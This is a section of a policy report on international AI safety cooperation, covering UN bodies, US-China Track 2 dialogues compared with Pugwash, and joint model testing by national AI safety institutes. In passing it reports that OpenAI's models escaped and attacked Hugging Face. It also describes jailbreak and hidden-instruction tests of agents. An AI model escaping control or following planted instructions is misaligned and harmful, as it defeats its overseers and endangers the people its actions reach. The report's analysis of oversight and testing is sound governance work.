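The UN General Assembly created two bodies in 2025 with a much wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, all serving in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

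The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report, published on July 1, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk of losing control grows as people give agents more freedom to act. Catastrophic risk takes up a modest part of the report, which also covers farming, jobs, languages, human rights and child safety.

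The panel had full discretion over the text and, as with the Safety Report, governments did not approve the wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had instead suggested an advisory council that could amend the text by a two-thirds vote, partly to win political support. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell whether the Chinese, Russian or American members agreed with the passages on loss of control.

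Five days later, all 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share lessons, so it was not going to produce an emergency procedure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two days of sessions on opportunities, unequal access, safety and human oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

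Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among policy experts two weeks after the Geneva talks. Several thought the panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the talks abstract. The panel has a three-year remit, but the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. That gives officials little time to form the working relationships that regular meetings are supposed to create.

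### Citing, accepting and acting

A government analyst can cite a report without accepting its concepts, and a government can accept the concepts without changing what it does. The clearest recent citation of the Safety Report in China is in an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy institute in Beijing, published on May 13, 2026, as Donald Trump began a visit to China. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which used the Safety Report to argue that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. The essay also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems.

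So the Safety Report reached people who write for Chinese policymakers. But the essay's conclusion that only China and the United States can lead the world to an effective framework does not come from the report, which makes no policy recommendations. The two governments agreed that week to start an AI dialogue, but nothing in the public record connects the decision to the essay, and the newsletter notes that such expert views are not official policy.

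Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary made the stronger claim that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are shaping work to track those risks. If true, this would show acceptance of the categories, and perhaps action on them. The claim is hard to check because the discussion was anonymous and the summary does not name the laws. Any similar categories in Chinese law could also have come from an earlier source.

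California offers a clearer case of an idea passing from researchers into a legal duty. Tanner and colleagues' summary describes the reporting rules in SB 53 as drawing on both the Safety Report and the state's own expert report on frontier AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the state report had already mentioned loss of control. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the state report, also helped write the Safety Report. But the law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, a condition that the Safety Report does not impose.

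People also carried ideas between the two international reports. Both use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments may act on too little evidence or wait until it is too late. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report's panel in 2025, also sits on the UN panel, as do two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Haas would expect an epistemic community to work this way. But because the reports are not independent, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

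News coverage is even weaker evidence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. China's state news agency was evidently willing to print the warning, but it took the quotation from the panel's press release, and its coverage does not show whether any ministry changed its plans.

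### Who gets to choose the concepts

Critics argue that the summits produce vague wording and favour the countries that joined first. The Safety Report's rules give some support to the second criticism. Seats on the first advisory panel went to the countries present at Bletchley, plus the UN, so the invitation list for one British summit determined which countries could comment on the drafts. The 2026 panel is still much smaller than the group that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

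The UN's organisers reply that their process is open to everyone. Secretary-General António Guterres promised a dialogue "with every nation at the same table" (United Nations, 2026). Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reported that the panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, not just the few countries that develop AI. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has described the panel in similar terms, which suggests the argument has some appeal in China.

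However, a seat does not give a country the means to check what it hears. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials will have to take much of the evidence on trust, so the panel's independence matters. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others objected in Tech Policy Press that some of the panel's funding comes from a private fund rooted in technology wealth. They wanted each member's interests published in detail, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts.

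Openness also does little to reduce vagueness, since a text acceptable to 193 governments is likely to be less specific than one that 27 ministers negotiated in Seoul. In an emergency between the United States and China, a precise text that both accept would be more useful than a general one that every country accepts. But an escaped AI system could be running on servers in a country that neither of them invited to the talks, and that country's officials would also need to understand the warning.

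## Unofficial dialogues, from Pugwash to AI

Unofficial dialogues are small and private, unlike UN meetings, which are open to every government and mostly on the record. Supporters credit these dialogues with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Some also credit them for the November 2024 statement in which the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence that the dialogues contributed to the treaty is fairly good, although other explanations remain plausible. There is little evidence so far that they contributed to the statement.

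### How an unofficial dialogue works

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which produced the paired glossaries, began on the margins of a July 2019 forum where Tsinghua held a session on AI, according to participants in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a US-China dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. Fu's standing probably mattered, since Chinese academics could hardly spend years discussing military AI with former Pentagon officials without some government approval.

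Private donors pay for the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. The teams meet in neutral countries, and each host chooses its own team. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, has led the Americans. Tsinghua draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, some of whom contribute without attending.

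Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams were more cautious and published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, said this reduced the pressure. He also gave the dinners a good deal of credit, and thought that having met in person helped the teams keep going when the pandemic moved their meetings to video calls.

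Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they may expect China to deploy unsafe systems quickly and feel pressure to do the same. A competent Chinese memo gives them less reason to expect this. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote the group crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell whose AI had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, American and Chinese participants played on the same team.

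The teams later began to publish papers together. One of them, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, includes Sisson's proposals for ranking the possible causes of a military crisis involving AI, with responses from Kahl and two Chinese participants. Kahl suggests that the two governments agree on how to verify voices and text on their official lines, because someone could use AI to imitate a counterpart during a crisis.

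The last step, carrying ideas from the meeting room to a ministry, is the least visible. Participants brief former colleagues, send them papers, or go back into government themselves. Ministries can ignore all of it. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, regards this as an advantage. He says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" and that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies.

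### Pugwash, Dartmouth and missile defence

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other intellectuals called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 participants from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who had a summer house there, paid for the meeting. Eaton's open sympathy for Moscow soon embarrassed the American scientists, and the organizers found other funding.

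The Dartmouth Conferences began in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organised the American side and invited writers, business leaders and former officials as well as scientists. The third conference coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the participants chose to keep talking. Cousins later carried messages between President Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the Vatican.

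Pugwash did more on missile defence. At its meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. Many people found this hard to accept, but an invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence would be almost useless against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the other country's missiles, the defence might stop the remaining 100. The other country would therefore see the defence as preparation for a first strike. It would build more missiles, which would probably cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

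Soviet participants were not persuaded at first. General Nikolai Talensky, who had attended Pugwash meetings, defended missile defence in print later in 1964. Between the large conferences, a smaller Soviet-American group continued the argument. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised the group with money from the Ford Foundation, and its American members included Henry Kissinger, later President Nixon's national security adviser.

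In June 1967 US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral and attack was immoral. A year later Moscow agreed to talks on limiting missiles and defences. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

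### Why Moscow changed its position

Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, traces the treaty to a community of American experts. Strategists and scientists, many of them around Harvard, MIT and RAND, worked out a theory of arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They disagreed about a lot but shared enough to oppose both disarmers and advocates of nuclear superiority. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so leaders had to rely on such theories instead of experience. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations took up the ideas, and American experts and officials carried them to Moscow through publications, Pugwash and eventually the negotiations. In this account the community was national, and the US government did much to spread its ideas.

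*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) gives Soviet scientists a larger role. They brought arguments home from Pugwash and the Doty group and used them to lobby their own leaders. Few outsiders could reach the top of the Soviet political system, but a scientist who did could change policy without having to win over a parliament or the public. American scientists had many more people they could talk to, but also many opponents who could block them.

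The simpler explanation is that missile defence was expensive and worked badly. The Soviet system around Moscow would have struggled against decoys and missiles with several warheads. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build its own defence, so Soviet leaders faced a race against a richer opponent with better electronics. That made a limit appealing even without a theory of stability. Nixon also had reason to settle, because the Senate had split evenly in 1969 over whether to build the American system.

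The timing fits both explanations. Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument in June 1967, and the Soviet government accepted talks in 1968. In between, Soviet leaders had another year to absorb the argument, but they also learned that the Americans were going to build an anti-missile system.

Many of the same American scientists also wanted to stop both countries from putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. Their reasoning was similar, since such missiles also make a first strike more tempting. But the United States was ahead and wanted to keep its lead, the Soviet Union did not want to freeze itself in second place, and the 1972 agreements left these warheads unrestricted. Expert contact evidently could not overcome strong government interests against a limit.

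Archives opened since the Cold War support parts of Evangelista's account. Party records show that Soviet delegates to Pugwash needed the Central Committee's approval to travel and reported back afterwards. Their reports regularly brought American arguments to the leadership, but also show that the delegates were far from independent scholars. In a July 1967 letter, since released from the archives, the nuclear weapons designer Andrei Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal for a joint halt to missile defences and asked to publish an article on the subject. The leadership refused. Sakharov's secret work had kept him away from Pugwash, and his letter responded to an official American offer, so a Soviet scientist could come to support a joint halt without attending a dialogue.

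Without a record of Soviet leaders explaining why they changed their minds, historians cannot settle the question. The most defensible reading is that cost and fear of American technology made a limit attractive, while years of discussion made it possible for Soviet negotiators to see the American proposal as sincere. If so, the discussions mattered, but less than supporters often claim. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* calls Pugwash influential in the missile-defence treaty and several others, and presents a new series of AI meetings as its successor. Noema is a magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of those meetings. Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced Soviet policy than the Dartmouth conferences, which lapsed between 1964 and January 1969, the years in which that policy changed.

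### The scientists' dialogues on AI

The new series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started it in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, organises each meeting with a different partner.

| Meeting | Partner or conveners | Main proposals in the statement |
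|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders | Coordinated international action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
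| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety checks on developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors |

The signatories include more than scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a researcher from Anthropic, executives of Chinese AI companies, an official of Singapore's technology regulator and Fu Ying. The company signatures may be especially valuable. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that Chinese AI company leaders have made fewer public statements about the risks than others, and cites the companies that signed in Beijing as an exception.

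The scientists have a fairly direct route to Chinese officials. After their discussions in Beijing and Shanghai, they met senior Chinese officials and presented their statements. IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but it doesn't name them or list anything they did afterwards. Its accounts of the first four meetings describe no similar session with senior American officials. In Venice the scientists met a group of policymakers and former leaders, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The dialogues could probably influence Washington only through the American participants' own contacts.

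The agenda has also shifted from what AI systems might do by themselves, which the scientists concentrated on in Beijing and Shanghai, to how people might misuse them. That is the main concern of the London text, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints in full. The signatories expected non-state actors with very little capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked the leading AI countries to share signs of such threats with each other, test models before release and delay release where necessary. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is probably an easier subject for Washington and Beijing, since neither government has to accuse the other of losing control of its own systems. The signatories mentioned loss of control as a later risk, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

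Other meetings have left less of a record. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had twice brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. Singapore has worked more publicly. *Strengthening global AI Safety* records that more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to a list of research priorities at a conference Singapore hosted in 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the list. An agreed list of research questions commits a government to very little, which may explain why so many people could support it.

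The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has been the steadiest. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026 and also describes Track 2 talks on loss of control, cyber threats and the combination of AI with biology.

### Links to the November 2024 statement

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

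Seven months earlier, Brookings had reported that its dialogue with Tsinghua had produced a common understanding on the same point. After Lima, the organisers began to link the dialogue to the leaders' agreement. Kahl said in January 2025 that the leaders had "endorsed this principle". Forrest, the funder, went further at the same event, saying that the agreement "came from the publication of a common glossary". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of dialogue with laying the groundwork for the decision.

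Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the governments took more than a year to agree on the statement, so they had already been negotiating for most of a year when the first glossary came out in August 2024.

Kahl's milder suggestion is possible, but the American government had other sources for the idea. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) recounts that the United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to human control. The State Department put the commitment into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it so that other countries would sign. That June, Sullivan proposed a global accord to keep a human in the decision, as Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported. China's position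 was similar. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quotes an analyst who pointed to a March 2024 speech in which China's UN ambassador called for weapon systems to remain under human control "at all times".

The wording offers a little support for the organisers. The three Western governments had promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would cover much of the warning and command system. Brookings and Tsinghua wrote only about the final decision, and so did Biden and Xi. Washington and Beijing might have borrowed the narrower wording, but they might equally have arrived at it themselves, because negotiators who cannot agree on a broad promise usually look for a smaller one.

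If the dialogue helped, it more likely did so in Beijing than in Washington. Sullivan describes Chinese officials as sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and notes that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. A Chinese expert who had discussed the question with Americans for years could have told the foreign ministry that the proposed language was not a trap. This is speculation, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not connect them with the statement, which is weak evidence either way because officials like to take credit themselves.

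An earlier event weakens any strong claim about what the dialogue achieved. In April 2024 Brookings wrote that the teams had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other. The governments held their first official talks on AI a few weeks later. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, called that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. After more than four years of private contact between the teams, the governments still had not agreed on what to discuss.

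### Influence, candour and espionage

Critics of unofficial dialogues usually complain that the participants have no power. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a similar point in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), arguing that official talks matter because they bring "the buy-in from Beijing". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, suspects that the Chinese government supports a new safety body more because it wants to take part in global discussions than because it fears catastrophe. If so, the Chinese experts whom foreigners meet most often may be useful to Beijing as diplomats but have little say over policy.

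Edelman replies that Track 2 should supply better ideas and can never claim more access than governments have. That defence is reasonable for slow work such as writing definitions, but weaker in an emergency, when access matters most. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the difficulty as an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who understand the most advanced systems and the governments that decide what to do in a crisis. Former officials such as Fu and Kahl can narrow the gap a little because serving officials return their calls. Kissinger's career suggests that the gap can also narrow when some participants later take office.

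Chinese experts may also hold back, as Soviet scientists certainly had to. A Chinese professor who contradicted the party on military policy would run a serious risk. On less sensitive subjects, Chinese experts have disagreed in public to some extent. At the Brookings event, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Xiao Qian replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the opposite and described a "fierce debate". But when a journalist asked how the two militaries' uses of AI differed, only Schneider answered. She said the United States had published policies on the subject and the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents.

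Careful speech has some value. A participant who repeats the official line shows which parts of it the government will defend, and Soviet delegates who had to report home may have carried American arguments further than independent scholars could have. More is lost when people stop attending. Xiao warns that researchers fear that merely taking part could cause trouble with future travel or academic exchanges, and wants meetings held online or in third countries.

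The worry about intelligence gathering is hard to dismiss because the same facts can serve both reassurance and espionage. A memo on how military AI fails shows the other side that its writers are careful, but it might also show where their systems are weak. Both superpowers' intelligence services took an interest in Pugwash. Kahl acknowledges the problem in his response to Sisson and proposes that the two countries exchange AI testing principles and descriptions of their procedures, but no code. The scenarios without named countries also help, since players can discuss an accident without describing their own forces. None of this would stop a participant from noting who knows what and who might be open to recruitment. Governments accept the same risk at most scientific conferences, though few of those cover a subject as sensitive as nuclear command.

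### Evaluating a private conversation

Nearly everything the public knows about the AI dialogues comes from people who organise, fund or attend them. They know the most, but they also need donors for the next round. Xiao said in 2025 that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts. Xiao also admitted that tension between the United States and China had limited its progress. The claim is more credible for that admission, but it is still a participant's judgement.

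Researchers who study unofficial diplomacy have tried to judge success better by dividing it into parts. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye 2007), a RAND study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, separates changes in the participants' thinking from the spread of their ideas to a wider circle and from changes in policy. Evaluators can examine the participants' thinking by interviewing them before and after a meeting. To follow the ideas further, they need dated documents to find the earliest appearance of a phrase, identify who passed it on, and check whether officials could have got it elsewhere. For the Lima statement, the most useful document would be a note showing when the two teams first agreed on human control. A note from 2020 would strengthen the organisers' case considerably because it would predate the three Western governments' 2022 commitment, while one from late 2023 would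 add almost nothing.

Interviews with officials who never attended would also help. So would a published list of every proposal the organisers had sent to a ministry, because outsiders could then see how many had led nowhere. At present the organisers point to the one that resembles an official statement, but any group that makes enough sensible proposals will eventually find one that governments adopt.

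Conveners could deposit dated minutes in an archive and release them after ten or fifteen years, when most participants would have left their posts. That would let historians check the AI dialogues as they have begun to check Pugwash. But the minutes could leak, and participants who know about them may say less. The Chinese participants would probably have the most to lose from a leak.

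## Working contacts among AI safety institutes

Staff at AI safety institutes work for their governments, unlike most people in the unofficial dialogues, who cannot act for theirs. Since 2024, several institutes have tested AI models together, which makes their testers a transgovernmental network. They also publish their results and the names of those involved, so outsiders can see much more of this work than of a private dialogue.

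### From San Francisco to Seoul

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the American institute was the first chair, and scientists from governments outside the network could attend the launch. The members chose to work on research, testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and sharing information more widely. The network's *Mission statement* sets out plans rather than duties, and members promise to share relevant research results only "as appropriate".

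The group has the same members today, but its name and leadership have changed. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would be Network Coordinator. Two months later the members listed eight points of agreement about testing, which *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises. For example, they agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them.

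The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It covers tests that software grades automatically, often with another AI model as the judge. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The excluded tests would reveal the most about loss of control, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the members met. Starting with automated tests was still reasonable, since they are among the first that a new evaluator is likely to run. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give particular attention to agents next.

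### Three institutes and one maths test

The joint tests were mainly meant to compare the institutes' methods, and the models' scores mattered less.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Material | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | Three public benchmarks | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Second, published June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | 699 prompts in the full set | Singapore, with separate runs by Australia and Japan |
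| Third, fraud and data leaks, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Third, hacking, published July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 tasks | Britain, the EU, Australia |

In the pilot, technical staff from three institutes met weekly and tested the same Meta model on the same school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and that they had set different limits on answer length. After the teams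 fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 when Britain's institute tested it, 77.5 for Singapore's and 82.7 for the United States'. The three institutes had deliberately written different prompts for this test. The US institute spent extra time writing detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. The US institute ran the third test alone, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the members concluded that native speakers should help with future tests.

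These differences would matter in an emergency. If one institute warns that a model can write working attack code and another replies that it can't, they may disagree about the model, or one may have tried harder to get a good result. Staff who took part in the pilot would know to ask for each other's prompts and length limits first. In the invented timetable from the start of this report, that should shorten the step of agreeing on what is happening. But the pilot teams had weeks to find out why their results differed, and anyone could download the model. They would have had much more trouble comparing logs from a company's secret system.

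### Deciding what counts as unsafe

The second exercise required more human judgement. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Singapore ran all the tests, and each institute then had people check the answers in one to three languages. On average, the checkers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and the gap was largest for jailbreaks.

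An AI judge also graded every answer. It disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning.

The institutes also found that they did not always agree on what was harmful. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test misuse, but the Canadian checkers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. They urged the network to consider local law when choosing prompts. After discussion, the institutes also added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category. These are small matters, but officials in an emergency could disagree in the same way about whether an AI system had done anything wrong.

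### Testing agents together

In their third exercise, the institutes tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a bank transfer. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, including one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks came from a malicious user, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle badly. Across the nine languages, the larger model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one on about 23%. Those rates were well below those for chat answers in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

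People had trouble agreeing about agents too, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The two AI judges did worse than the judge in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The institutes had learned from the earlier round to hide the AI judges' verdicts from the human checkers. The Canadian team noticed that agents sometimes seemed safe in Farsi only because they failed to carry out harmful instructions. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

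Britain led the hacking strand. Three institutes ran two open models on 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle per set-up. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem, and the analysts found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's on the easier set of puzzles. In one puzzle, the instructions named the wrong file. The joint report's analysis names "Model E" as the one that got worse when the testers made its output more random, but its recommendations name "Model F". A similar error in an urgent warning could lead officials to investigate the wrong system.

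The contributor lists give a rough idea of how often the same people worked together. The second exercise credits 46 people and the third credits 70. Of the 46, 33 (about seven in ten) also worked on the third. The reports came out only about a month apart, so the overlap does not show that the contacts will last for years. Still, testers in Seoul have probably argued about borderline answers with people they know by name in Singapore or Ottawa.

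### Agreements and tests in pairs

Some of the closest work is between the British and American institutes. In April 2024 the two countries signed an agreement for their institutes to carry out at least one joint test and explore staff exchanges. That November the institutes published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks because the two had run "separate but complementary tests". Parallel tests give staff less reason to argue over each other's logs than the pilot did, but both institutes had early access to the same company's model, which the wider network's exercises did not provide.

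In the third exercise, testers noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, for instance because an agent did not realise that the data was private. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) cites that finding as the reason for the two institutes' joint evaluation. It describes the tasks as ordinary office and customer service work with several steps. The joint evaluation is some of the best evidence that the network creates lasting ties, because two members continued the work without the rest.

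Staff moves are harder to track. Oliver Guest, who worked at the think tank IAPS, joined the British institute in 2026. Guest had earlier co-written *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), which advised members to agree on what kinds of information to share. A move like that brings outside ideas into one institute. Secondments between institutes would probably do more to build emergency contacts, because a seconded official learns who makes decisions at the host institute.

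### No public duty to call

The network has no public emergency contact list and no published procedure for an official who learns of an AI incident, such as an escaped model. No public document obliges a member to notify the others of such an incident. Members may well have each other's phone numbers, and two institutes could have a confidential arrangement.

Members have not settled what they may tell each other, and still listed this as an open question in February 2026, 15 months after the launch. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible about methods, but would withhold dangerous details, such as test material on biological weapons or ways of defeating a model's safeguards. That is sensible for a published report, but in an emergency a foreign institute might need those details to tell whether its own systems were at risk, and somebody would have to decide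 quickly whether to release them. Members could make that decision easier by agreeing beforehand on who may approve an exception.

### Changes in Washington

People worried about the American institute from the start. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether doubts about its future would hamper cooperation. The institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and with a changed mission. In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and "counter authoritarian influence". (NIST is the US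 standards agency that houses CAISI.)

The British institute also changed its name and went on to lead the hacking tests, so a new name does not by itself break a working relationship. American participation is a better measure, and it is mixed. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not among the participants named in the second and third exercises, the two largest rounds of shared work. It did remain in the network. CAISI wrote software that the hacking testers used, and it hosted the San Diego meeting.

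CAISI's leadership has been much less stable. Collin Burns left the top job within a week in April 2026. Officials had pushed Burns out over earlier work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict, according to Washington Post sources cited by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). News of the resignation came within days of OpenAI finding evidence that its models had escaped. A foreign institute director who wanted to ask about the attack would have needed to know who was leading CAISI at the time.

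Testers further down may have stayed and could still answer a technical question, but they would have less influence over what the US government did next. InternetUA also reports that CAISI was not among the agencies the White House named in July for a new programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. However, Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe CAISI as the government's main point of contact with the leading AI companies, which is one reason they suggest it could support a channel with Beijing. An ally who calls CAISI will probably reach people who know whom to ask at OpenAI, but those people may not be able to get a decision from the White House.

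### Britain's link to China

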